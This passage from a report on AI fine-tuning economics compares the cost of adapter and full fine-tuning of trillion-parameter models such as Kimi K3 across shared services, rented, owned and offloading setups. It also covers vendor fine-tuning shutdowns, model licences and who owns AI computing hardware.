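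The remedy is to process enough text in each step to keep the GPU busy while the data moves. Suppose the GPU performs 250 trillion operations per second, about what Yuan and colleagues measured on a fast chip, and each token takes eight operations per active parameter, including recalculation. Transfer and computation then take equally long when

3 × 2 × total parameters ÷ 26 billion = 8 × active parameters × tokens ÷ 250 trillion

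This is about 7,000 tokens per step for a dense model of any size, and about 190,000 for K3, which has 27 times as many total parameters as active ones. Mixture-of-experts models suit offloading less well because every expert's weights must be moved to the accelerator, even though each expert does little computation there.

Both MegaTrain and a similar system, *Horizon-LM* (2026), have trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on one H200 with 1.5 TB of main memory. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OOM*, trained a slightly larger model, a 122-billion-parameter mixture of experts, on four H100s. Their system reduces transfers between main memory and the GPUs by keeping some experts permanently on the GPUs when there is room. On a smaller model, this cut the time for one training step from 8.5 to 5.0 seconds.

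KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes another approach, in which the experts never move to the GPU and the ordinary processor does their calculations. This made it possible to train an adapter for DeepSeek-V3 on two GPUs, but ordinary processors are slow at this kind of arithmetic. The last column of the table shows how long one pass through the hospital's notes would take at each measured speed.

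| System | Model and method | GPUs | Main memory | Tokens per second | 25 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOM | 122 billion, full | four H100s | 1.7 TB | 10,000 to 10,900 | about 40 minutes |
| KTransformers | 671 billion, LoRA | two 48 GB RTX 4090s | 1.2 to 1.3 TB | 40 | 7 days |
| MegaTrain | 14 billion, full | one 24 GB RTX 3090 | 0.1 TB | 341 | 20 hours |

The speeds were measured on different models and text lengths, so they can't be used to rank the systems. On the same 35-billion-parameter model and hardware, Yang and colleagues found their own system 2.5 to 6.6 times as fast as MegaTrain and at least 26 times as fast as KTransformers. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.6.1*, an update from April 2026, halves the main memory needed. MegaTrain's 0.1 TB is below Yuan and colleagues' own minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, but even the 0.17 TB implied by that minimum would fit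 in a good workstation.

Offloading barely affects quality because the calculations stay the same. OOM's error on held-out text stayed within 0.11% of that from ordinary training, and Yuan and colleagues got nearly identical accuracy with and without their system. The main limit on offloading is main memory. At the 14 bytes per parameter that OOM used, K3 would need about 40 TB, as much as 19 servers like the one Yang and colleagues used.

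Companies that fully fine-tune K3 therefore combine offloading with a cluster. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, keeps much of the optimizer state in main memory across many B300 servers. One saved copy of the training state takes 28 TB, and writing it to shared storage could take over an hour before they improved the software.

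### Training a smaller model instead

KVCache-AI also ran one of the few direct tests of a small fine-tuned model against a very large one. Both were DeepSeek models with rank-8 adapters, one with 14 billion parameters by the developers' count and one with 671 billion. The models had to imitate a style of translated prose, scored by overlap with reference texts (BLEU-4), and answer multiple-choice questions about medicine in Africa.

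| | Style, BLEU-4 | Medical questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, original | 2.9 | 6% |
| 14 billion, fine-tuned | 11.2 | 48% |
| 671 billion, original | 1.0 | 58% |
| 671 billion, fine-tuned | 11.5 | 79% |

After fine-tuning, the small model matched the large one on style but remained far behind on medical knowledge, where even the large model without fine-tuning beat it. Much of the small model's improvement from its initial score of 6% probably came from learning the expected answer format, since 6% is worse than guessing. KVCache-AI calls these results preliminary. The small model dates from 2024, and newer models of its size are much better, although large models have improved too.

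Feng and Bertoncini report a similar advantage for size in reinforcement learning. On a long coding task, K3 took 50 training steps and less than a day to match the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. Applied Compute sells this training and has not published the scores. Jiang argues that a small change to a much stronger model can be better than fully training a weaker one. If that is right, an adapter for K3 is usually a better choice than full fine-tuning of a mid-sized model, unless the organisation has a very large dataset.

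A small model may be the better choice for the hospital anyway, because the task is mostly about style and the hospital could fully fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model in less than a day on one gaming card. It should still check whether the small model makes more medical errors, which a measure of style would not detect.

### A test at K3's scale

Applied Compute can fully fine-tune K3 and LMSYS can train adapters for it, but they have worked on different tasks, so their results don't show how the two methods compare. A direct comparison would require training K3 both ways on the same data, with several learning rates for each method and at least three runs at the best rate. The test should include clinical notes or similar documents, a reinforcement learning task, and about 10 billion tokens in a language K3 handles poorly. It should also measure how much general ability each version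 loses, and include a fully fine-tuned small model for comparison.

The rough limit on adapter capacity implies that, on the language data, a rank-1 adapter should keep up with full fine-tuning for about the first 3 billion tokens and then fall behind, while a rank-16 adapter should keep up to the end. If rank 16 also fell behind early, a university with one server would be getting a weaker form of fine-tuning than a company with a cluster, even on datasets that should fit within the adapter's capacity.

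## What fine-tuning costs and who can pay

Anyone who can spend about $242 on computing can train an adapter for a trillion-parameter model on a shared service, provided the first run succeeds. Renting a server for the same run costs about twice as much, and buying one costs around $500,000. Training every parameter takes at least eight servers. In a small project, though, the largest expense is usually paying people to prepare the data and check the results.

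### One job, priced four ways

This example fine-tunes Kimi K2.6, a later version of K2 with a trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active. Training makes two passes through the hospital's 25 million tokens of clinical notes, for a total of 50 million tokens. All four routes train an adapter.

Few projects get by with one clean run. The full bills therefore also assume:

- trial and failed runs that use another 100 million tokens, mostly to find a good learning rate;
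- ten rounds of evaluation, in each of which the model drafts 2,000 test notes, reading 1,500 tokens and writing 500 for each;
- 40 hours of staff time for data, evaluation and review, at $100 an hour including overheads, plus 60 hours if the staff also have to run the machines and the training software.

The staff hours are guesses. A team that has done this before might need half as many, but one that hits an unreported loading error, as Patronus AI did, could need far more.

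### Tinker's price and why it is low

Tinker charges by the token. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists K2.6 at $4.84 per million training tokens for texts of up to 32,000 tokens, so the final run costs

50 × $4.84 = $242

That was still the price in mid-November. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that on 17 July 2026 Thinking Machines raised its training prices by about 10% and its prices for reading prompts and generating text by about 50%, citing rising compute costs. The training price for K2.6 went from $4.40 to $4.84, which added $22 to this job. Beam, which published the comparison, rents out GPUs and competes with Tinker, but the comparison's new K2.6 prices match Thinking Machines' own list.

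| Model on Tinker | Total parameters | Active parameters | Longest text, tokens | 50 million training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | all | 32,000 | $22 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 64,000 | $75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | all | 64,000 | $205 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 32,000 | $242 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 64,000 | $281 |
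| Kimi K2.6, long texts | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 128,000 | $770 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 256,000 | $1,600 |

K3.1 Pro, a later version of K3 with the same number of parameters, is the largest model on the service, according to Thinking Machines' *What's new*.

Thinking Machines charges only 18% more to train K2.6 than Qwen3.8-27B, although K2.6 has 37 times as many parameters. The company prices mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters, and the two models have similar numbers of active parameters. But it has to keep all of K2.6's parameters in memory, so this pricing only works if many customers share that memory.

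LoRA lets customers share one copy of K2.6's frozen parameters, which takes up about half a terabyte at 4 bits. When training texts from several customers arrive together, the accelerators can run them all through the shared parameters and apply each customer's adapter only to that customer's tokens. Customers can't share parameters this way with full fine-tuning, because each would end up with a different version of K2.6 and would need a complete copy of it, with its own optimizer state.

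Sharing also keeps the hardware busy. Eight B200s can hold K2.6 and an adapter, and they rent for about $71 an hour at recent market rates. A company renting them and charging $4.84 per million tokens would have to train on 14.7 million tokens an hour, or about 4,100 a second, to break even. At that speed the hospital's final run would take only 3.4 hours, so the company needs a steady stream of other customers. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes software that moves capacity from one model to another as demand changes.

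A company that owns its chips can break even at a much lower speed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of each B200 at $1.73 an hour for a very large cloud company, as of July 2026. Eight would cost about $14 an hour, which customers' payments for K2.6 would cover at 800 tokens a second. Thinking Machines probably pays more than that. Without its accounts, outsiders can't tell whether the $4.84 price is profitable or subsidised by investors.

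Active parameters don't explain every price on the list, either. Inkling 2 Small and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B both have 17 billion active parameters, yet training Inkling 2 Small costs less than a quarter as much. Thinking Machines made Inkling 2 Small itself, so it may have optimized its software for the model, or it may be selling the training cheaply to attract customers.

The trial and failed runs cost another $484, and the evaluation about $121. Storage is free up to 100 GB and then costs $0.10 per gigabyte a month. Computing charges total about $850, and the staff cost $4,000.

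AI agents may reduce staff costs. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) describes a demonstration by Thinking Machines in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model by itself. It wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, and the small model's prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%. Thinking Machines chose the example itself, and a hospital would still need a clinician to judge the notes.

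Reinforcement learning costs more because the customer pays for every answer the model writes as well as for training on it. Suppose K2.6 writes 32 answers to each of 10,000 mathematics problems, as in one of Schulman's LoRA experiments, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens. Generating those 320 million tokens costs $1,757 and training on them costs $1,549. The total is about $3,300, compared with about $2,600 before July. Models that reason at length can write ten times as much per answer, which would multiply the cost by ten.

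### Renting eight B200s

Rents for the newest chips rose throughout 2026. In June, 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported a rise in the hourly rent of a B200 from $2.63 to $5.10, and said that providers had no capacity left to rent on demand. Ornn and SemiAnalysis, which track these prices, recorded further rises in the autumn, according to InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

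| Source of the price | Early September 2026 | Early December 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | $6.38 | $8.92 | 40% |
| SemiAnalysis | $5.52 | $6.62 | 20% |

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a higher figure of $9.52 for a B200 in late November, and $10.85 for a B300. The range is wide because trackers cover different deals, and a customer who rents a few chips for a day usually pays more than one who signs for a year.

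Other reports suggest that rents are falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200 and B300) from $15.50 to about $11. But $15.50 was far above every tracker's average, so the cut mostly brought SpaceX closer to what others were charging. New US limits on serving Chinese customers have also freed some chips, but Ornn saw only one small dip when the limits took effect and no continuing decline.

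钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports figures from Silicon Data, another price tracker. Between May and November, the rent for immediate use of a B200 rose by 28%, while rents rose by 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts. The smaller increases on longer contracts suggest that customers don't expect today's rents to last two years.

At Ornn's price of $8.92 per chip per hour, eight B200s cost $71 an hour. The final run takes about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, at six per active parameter per token. At the 250 trillion operations per second per chip that Yuan and colleagues measured, the run would take 80 minutes. A small team is unlikely to get near that speed with a trillion-parameter mixture of experts. At a fifth of that speed, the run takes nearly seven hours, or eight with loading and saving, and costs $571. Renting is cheaper than Tinker's $242 only if the run, including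 loading and saving, takes less than 3.4 hours.

Customers who rent GPUs also pay for the time when they aren't training. The trial and failed runs take 16 hours and the evaluation perhaps 6. Installing software, loading the model and finding errors could easily take another 40. The total is then 70 hours, or about $5,000, and the final run is little more than a tenth of that. Huynh estimates that renting becomes cheaper than Tinker when the customer keeps the GPUs busy more than 40 to 50% of the time, at least for jobs that fit on one server.

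Older chips can reduce this cost. Hyperstack charged $2 an hour for each H100 it used to run K3. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for K2.6 and its adapter, and at that price they cost $32 an hour, less than half as much as the eight B200s. They are slower, but that matters little when set-up takes most of the hours. Renting is even cheaper for small models. Huynh estimates that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 50 million tokens takes less than $5 of A100 time, compared with $22 on Tinker.

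### Buying a server

Rents also give a rough idea of what the chips cost to buy. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reported in December that a cloud company could recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months. Nine months is 6,570 hours, so at $6.62 to $8.92 an hour the chip costs $43,000 to $59,000, and eight cost $350,000 to $470,000. This probably overstates the price of the chips, since it assumes that customers rent them around the clock and that running them costs nothing. But a server also needs processors, network cards and main memory, and 2 TB of main memory now costs about $40,000. A reasonable budget for an eight-chip server is about $500,000.

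Over four years, that is $125,000 a year. Electricity for a 16-kilowatt load, including cooling, adds about $21,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a small allowance for repairs brings the total to $150,000. The cost of each working hour depends on how much the owner uses the machine:

| Share of the year in use | Cost per hour of use | Compared with renting at $71 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $171 | 2.4 times as much |
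| 24% | $71 | the same |
| 50% | $34 | about half |
| 100% | $17 | about a quarter |

Buying a server makes sense for a department whose members keep it busy every night, but not for a research group that trains one adapter a term. If the server is in use half the time, the 70 hours for this job cost about $2,400.

Some buyers have to own the machine they train on. Thinking Machines has added encryption, access controls and private network connections to Tinker, but the training still happens on the company's hardware. If the hospital's rules forbid that, adapting K2.6 would cost it at least tens of thousands of dollars up front instead of a few hundred.

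### Offloading to ordinary memory

KVCache-AI's KTransformers trained an adapter for DeepSeek-V3 with two GPUs and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of main memory. K2.6 in the same form should fit in 2 TB, which takes 32 server memory modules of 64 GB each.

At the end of May, those modules cost $1,200 to $1,300 each, or $38,000 to $42,000 for the set. A year earlier, the set would have cost $8,000 to $16,000. If prices have risen since May by the 10 to 15% that TrendForce forecast for the last quarter, the set now costs $42,000 to $48,000. Two GPUs, processors and a case might add $15,000, bringing the machine to about $60,000. The newer version of KTransformers needs half the main memory, which would save around $20,000.

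The machine is cheap for what it can hold but extremely slow. At the 40 tokens per second that KTransformers reached, the final run takes two weeks. Trial runs, failed runs, set-up and a reduced evaluation bring the total to about two months. If the machine is in use half the time over four years, it costs $88 a day including electricity, or $5,300 for the job, slightly more than renting eight B200s for 70 hours. This kind of offloading suits people who already own a server with a lot of memory, or who can't send their data elsewhere and are willing to wait.

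### The full bills

| | Tinker | Rented server | Owned server | Offloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the machine | – | – | $500,000 | $60,000 |
| Final run | $242 | $571 | $274 | $1,270 |
| Trial and failed runs | $484 | $1,142 | $548 | $2,530 |
| Evaluation, set-up and idle time | $121 | $3,280 | $1,580 | $1,450 |
| Staff | $4,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total for this job | $4,850 | $15,000 | $12,400 | $15,300 |

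The costs in the last two columns include only the job's share of a machine that other people also use. If the machine ran only this job, the owner would have to count its full purchase price.

Staff account for more than 80% of the Tinker bill and about two thirds of the rented one. If rents doubled, the rented job would cost only a third more. The price of memory and the chips that carry it therefore has little effect on the cost of adapter training when customers pay only for the hours or tokens they use. Tinker is the cheapest route mainly because it saves 60 hours of engineering, worth $6,000 on these assumptions. Its lower computing charges save another $4,150.

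The ranking would be different for a graduate student whose time nobody bills. Without staff time, Tinker costs $850, and an idle server the university already owns costs little more than its electricity.

### Full fine-tuning of the same model

Training all of K2.6's parameters takes 16 TB of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. Each B300 has about 262 GB usable, so training needs at least 62 chips, or eight servers of eight chips each. At EconoTimes' price of $10.85 per chip-hour, those 64 B300s cost $694 an hour.

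The computation for 50 million tokens would take only about an hour on eight linked servers. Loading the model and saving 16 TB of parameters and optimizer state could take two more, so the final run would cost $2,080, nearly nine times Tinker's price. Three such runs, plus the same 46 hours of evaluation, set-up and idle time as on the single rented server, would take 55 hours and cost $38,000. Working with linked servers also requires specialists, and 300 hours of their time would add $30,000.

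| | Adapter on Tinker | Full fine-tuning, rented by the hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $242 | $2,080 | 9 |
| All computing charges | $850 | $38,000 | 45 |
| Total with staff | $4,850 | $68,000 | 14 |

Even $68,000 is optimistic. Eight servers leave less than 0.8 TB for activations, so the training texts would have to be short. Jiang's minimum for full-parameter reinforcement learning on a K2 model was 288 GPUs, which would cost $3,100 an hour at the same price per GPU. A provider may also refuse to rent out 64 linked B300s for only a little over two days. Renting them for a month costs about $507,000. Buying eight servers would cost about $4.6 million if B300s sell for 14% more than B200s, as they rent for. K3 needs 22 servers, which cost $1.4 million a month to rent.

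The offloading system that Yang and colleagues built may be a cheaper way to fine-tune K2.6. It would need 14 TB of main memory, which costs about $270,000 at the May price, a small fraction of $4.6 million. However, they have tested the system only on much smaller models.

The number of training tokens hardly affects any of these figures. Someone with a tenth of the hospital's notes would need the same 64 chips for nearly as many hours. Full fine-tuning therefore makes most sense for the very large datasets on which it outperforms adapters.

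### The cost of using the result

Running the adapted model also costs money. If the hospital has 50,000 new notes a year and each takes 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, running K2.6 at Tinker's prices would cost about $300 a year. But those prices are for testing a model during training, and Huynh advises customers to export the adapter and run it elsewhere. Thinking Machines' own hosting service is still in beta and supports only its Inkling models.

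Renting eight B200s around the clock to run the adapted K2.6 would cost $52,000 a month, more than ten times the Tinker bill for training it. Nearly all of that would pay for idle chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a large cloud company that keeps its own B200s busy can run models of K2.6's design for $0.06 to $0.50 per million tokens, depending on how fast each user wants replies. A small organisation therefore needs either a smaller model or a host that can serve many customers' adapters from one copy of K2.6. The 14-billion-parameter model that the hospital could train on a gaming card can also run on that card, which may be reason enough to choose it for clinical notes.

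### What different organisations can afford

An individual with a few hundred dollars can now do a fine-tuning run that would have needed a company's cluster a few years ago. New Tinker customers received $150 of free credit in July, which would cover more than half of the $242 run. Huynh cites a tutorial in which fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 7,244 examples cost about $25, including failed runs. Individuals do the work themselves, so staff costs don't stop them, but a lack of skill might.

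University groups often have machines but little cash. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or lower on a five-point scale, and only a tenth had access to H100s, then the leading chip. The survey was small, and universities have since bought newer hardware, but the shortage has made it much more expensive. A server with eight A100s, good academic equipment at the time, has slightly too little memory to train an adapter for K2.6. Most research grants can cover an $850 charge on Tinker, and Thinking Machines also awards grants for research and teaching.

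Public programmes can give academics computing time that they couldn't afford themselves. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers apply for computing time, much of which government agencies and companies contribute. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the full programme over six years. That is about $430 million a year, which could pay for more than 800 month-long rentals of 64 B300s annually, though the money would also have to fund data, software, training and every other kind of AI research.

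Britain built a national machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so 167 of them, or 3% of the machine, could hold K2.6 for full fine-tuning. A national programme can thus easily support this work for a few groups at a time, but not for every department that might want it. Applicants also have to wait for a decision before they can run anything.

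For start-ups, the decision depends more on priorities than on ability to pay. A company with $2 million in the bank can easily afford $15,000 for an adapter. Full fine-tuning would cost $68,000 to $500,000, a noticeable part of its money, and the company would have to compete with much richer ones for the specialists. Large companies can afford either method, and for them a $500,000 server that keeps confidential data in-house costs about as much as two or three engineers for a year.

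Frontier laboratories spend far more. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a month of full fine-tuning on K3 would cost less than 1% of that. Mistral used 4,000 GPUs for about two months to train Large 4, which also has a trillion parameters. At current B200 rental prices, that would cost about $52 million, more than 200,000 times the price of the hospital's final run on Tinker.

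The budgets in this table are rough assumptions about what each could spend on one project.

| Who | Budget for one project | Adapter for a trillion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Up to $500 | Yes, one or two runs on a shared service | No |
| University group | $1,000 to $50,000 | Yes, on a shared service or a briefly rented server | Only with a public allocation or a company's help |
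| Start-up | $10,000 to $500,000 | Yes, by any route except perhaps buying a server | Possible, if the company can hire the specialists |
| Large company | $1 million or more | Yes, including on its own server | Yes, on rented or owned servers |
| Frontier laboratory | $100 million or more | Yes, many at once | Yes, including models as large as K3 |
| National programme | $100 million or more a year, shared among many projects | Yes, for hundreds of groups | Yes, for a limited number of groups at a time |

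## Who controls access to models and hardware

On 6 January 2027 OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs. Amazon has already retired the only Anthropic model that its customers could fine-tune, and Google offers fine-tuning mainly on its cheaper Gemini models. Anyone who wants to fine-tune one of the strongest models therefore has to choose one with published weights. The largest of these come from Chinese companies, and a few American companies own much of the hardware that could train them.

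### OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI announced the closure on 7 May 2026. The schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of products it is retiring, has three stages:

| Date | Who loses the ability to start new jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with OpenAI |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
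| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else |

Customers can keep using their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base model, which may happen soon. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI shut down all tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a small, fast model from April 2025. It had given six months' notice and recommended GPT-5.4 nano as a replacement, but that model was never on its public list of models available for fine-tuning. A company that had tuned the old model to sort its customers' messages would have to try to get the same results by prompting the new one.

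OpenAI's stated reason for closing the service is that its newer models rarely need fine-tuning. Outsiders can't easily test this claim, because most of them never had the chance to fine-tune those models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to training on example answers, lists only GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. Earlier customers could also tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a few older models. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* opened reinforcement learning to customers, the company's first fine-tuning method for models that reason before answering. It also offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their datasets, which OpenAI said could help improve future models. Nadella's complaint that customers give away knowledge to AI companies applies well to this offer.

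GPT-5 came closest to being an exception. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide for its cloud customers, lists GPT-5 for reinforcement learning, but only in a private preview. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is therefore right that GPT-5 can be fine-tuned through a service, but only selected customers can do it. Sawers reports that OpenAI won't add any models while it winds down its fine-tuning service.

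### Google, Anthropic and Amazon

Google is expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI is closing one. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example. Customers choose the adapter's size, so the method is probably a form of LoRA. In September 2026 Google added reinforcement learning in preview, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Customers can write a program to score the model's answers or have another model score them.

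Google has been slower to open its larger models to fine-tuning. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) listed the tunable models in June. Despite the headline, the newest Pro model on the list was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all the newer models were from the cheaper Flash line. Such a delay can leave customers without a replacement for a model they have tuned. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's forum, a customer who used a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro daily asked what to do when Google shut that model down, since no Gemini 3 model could yet be tuned.

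Anthropic has offered fine-tuning only through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, and only for one small model, Claude 3 Haiku. AWS opened it to all customers in November 2024 (*Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). Amazon offered it in a single region, where it moved the model to "legacy" status on 10 March 2026 and shut the model down on 10 September. Customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on a legacy model (AWS, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*), so the service had in effect already closed when Sawers counted it as an alternative to OpenAI's in May 2026.

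Amazon has also closed most of its other fine-tuning options. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists 15 models, but by the end of September nine of them, including all seven from Meta, had reached legacy status or been shut down. The remaining language models are all from Amazon's own Nova family. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, that Amazon is winding down most of that family too, to concentrate on a single frontier model.

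Amazon released that model, Ergo, at the start of December and published its weights. *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026) reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. In Amazon's results, Ergo came second to Kimi K3.1 Pro on two tests of coding and office automation, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Full fine-tuning would take about 17.6 TB of memory, while training an adapter would take about 0.75 TB if a 4-bit version of the model works well.

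| Owner | Language models open to new fine-tuning jobs | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for recent users only | Closes on 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Reinforcement learning in preview |
| Anthropic | None listed | No replacement for Claude 3 Haiku announced |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite and three older Nova models | Customers can download Ergo and train it themselves |

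Large customers may have private arrangements that don't appear on any public list, as the GPT-5 preview suggests. A hospital or university department is unlikely to get such an arrangement.

### What the Kimi K3 licence allows

Using an open-weight model also requires permission, in the form of a licence, and Moonshot AI has made its licence stricter. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) for K2 adds one condition to a standard open-source licence, and the K3 licence adds a second, aimed at companies that sell access to the model.

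| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model and selling products based on it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Displaying the model's name | Required for products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The same, except for internal use and certified partners |
| Selling the model, or fine-tuning of it, as a service | No further condition | Requires an agreement with Moonshot if the seller and its affiliates earn over $20 million in any 12 months |

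The $20 million threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from K3, and a small host with a large parent company has to include the parent's sales. Interconnected, a newsletter about technology and China, calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Exploring ChatGPT relays a Reuters report that Moonshot is asking some hosts for up to 30% of their revenue from the model. Hosts may pass some of that cost on to their users. Willison found seven companies offering K3 on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

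A hospital that fine-tunes K3 on its own notes doesn't need an agreement, because it isn't selling access to a model. A very large hospital group that sends patients letters written by K3 might still have to display the name under the naming rule, because Moonshot AI defines internal use as use that makes neither the model nor its outputs available to third parties. A university can fine-tune K3 and publish the result, but a cloud company that wanted to sell the university's version would still need an agreement with Moonshot, because the conditions also cover derivative works.

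The clause affects small organisations mainly through services like Tinker, because it covers fine-tuning as well as inference. Someone without a server gets K3 on the terms that Moonshot and a host agree on. Someone who downloads it and has enough memory can ignore those negotiations, and the licence has no expiry date.

### Will developers keep publishing their best models?

Few companies have published models with a trillion parameters or more. They include Moonshot and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and now Amazon in the United States. If two or three of them stopped publishing them, people who adapt very large models would soon be working with old ones.

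Some Chinese companies have become less open with their models. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, notes that MiniMax's licence for M2.7 bans commercial use without written permission, and that Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6-Plus closed. Both companies had reason to restrict access, as do the other Chinese developers, because when anyone can run a model, other companies collect much of the money it earns.

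Openness also has commercial advantages. Interconnected says that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the later ones. Alibaba has since promised to release its much larger Qwen3.8, and Amazon, whose Nova models were closed, has released an open model, Ergo. Amazon can profit from Ergo without charging for the parameters because it rents out the machines to run it. A start-up without a cloud business has more reason to add conditions like those in K3's licence.

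Hosts also retire open-weight models. Amazon removed Llama 3.1 405B from Bedrock in July 2026 and will remove Kimi K2 Thinking in March 2027, about 17 months after Moonshot released it. A customer who tuned an open model can move to another host or rent a server if the first host lets them export the adapter. A customer who tuned Claude 3 Haiku has to start again with another model.

| Way of adapting a model | Who can end the arrangement | What the customer keeps |
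|---|---|---|
| Closed model, through its owner's service | The owner, or the cloud company that hosts it | The training data |
| Open-weight model, through a shared service | The host, or the developer if the host needs its agreement | The training data, and the adapter if exported |
| Open-weight model on rented accelerators | The cloud company | The data, the adapter and the full model |
| Open-weight model on an owned server | Nobody in the short term | Everything, including the machine |

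Each row gives the customer more control than the one above it and usually costs more, at least for a small job.

### Who owns and uses AI computing power

Companies that train frontier models do not yet use most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. This unit counts each chip by its arithmetic speed relative to an Nvidia H100.

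| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented from cloud companies |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its own data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under 2 million | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 million | Mostly Meta |
| All five | Probably under half of the world's total | |

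OpenAI's figure is the firmest because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres have. The figures for Google and Meta are rougher because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI guesses that each lab gets about half of its parent company's hardware. The total is also uncertain because chips take time to install. If the delay were six months rather than three, only about 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running.

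For a would-be customer, the most important distinction is between companies that own chips and companies that rent them from others. Google owned about a quarter of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own little and rent from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those cloud companies can therefore decide whether to rent a scarce group of linked accelerators to one large customer for several years or to many small ones by the hour.

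Fully fine-tuning Kimi K3 takes 22 servers, or 176 B300s. A B300 does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so those servers amount to less than 0.003% of the hardware that Epoch AI thinks was running. The world has plenty of accelerators for this work, but much of the hardware that frontier labs don't use is already running recommendation systems, image and video generators, and models from smaller developers.

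The largest customers' computing power is also growing faster than the supply. OpenAI's grew about four-fold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of a 30% rise in rental prices in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of one xAI data centre and all of another, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Small customers can't compete for capacity on that scale, though they can still rent what is left over or use a service that already has its own capacity.

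### Export controls and China's open models

The US government also decides who may have accelerators. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The rules limited processing speed but not memory capacity. Nvidia responded by making the H20 for Chinese customers. It has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory, more than an H100, but does 16-bit arithmetic at only about 15% of the H100's speed. K3's download would fit on 17 H20s or 20 H100s, so the early rules did little to stop Chinese companies from storing very large models.

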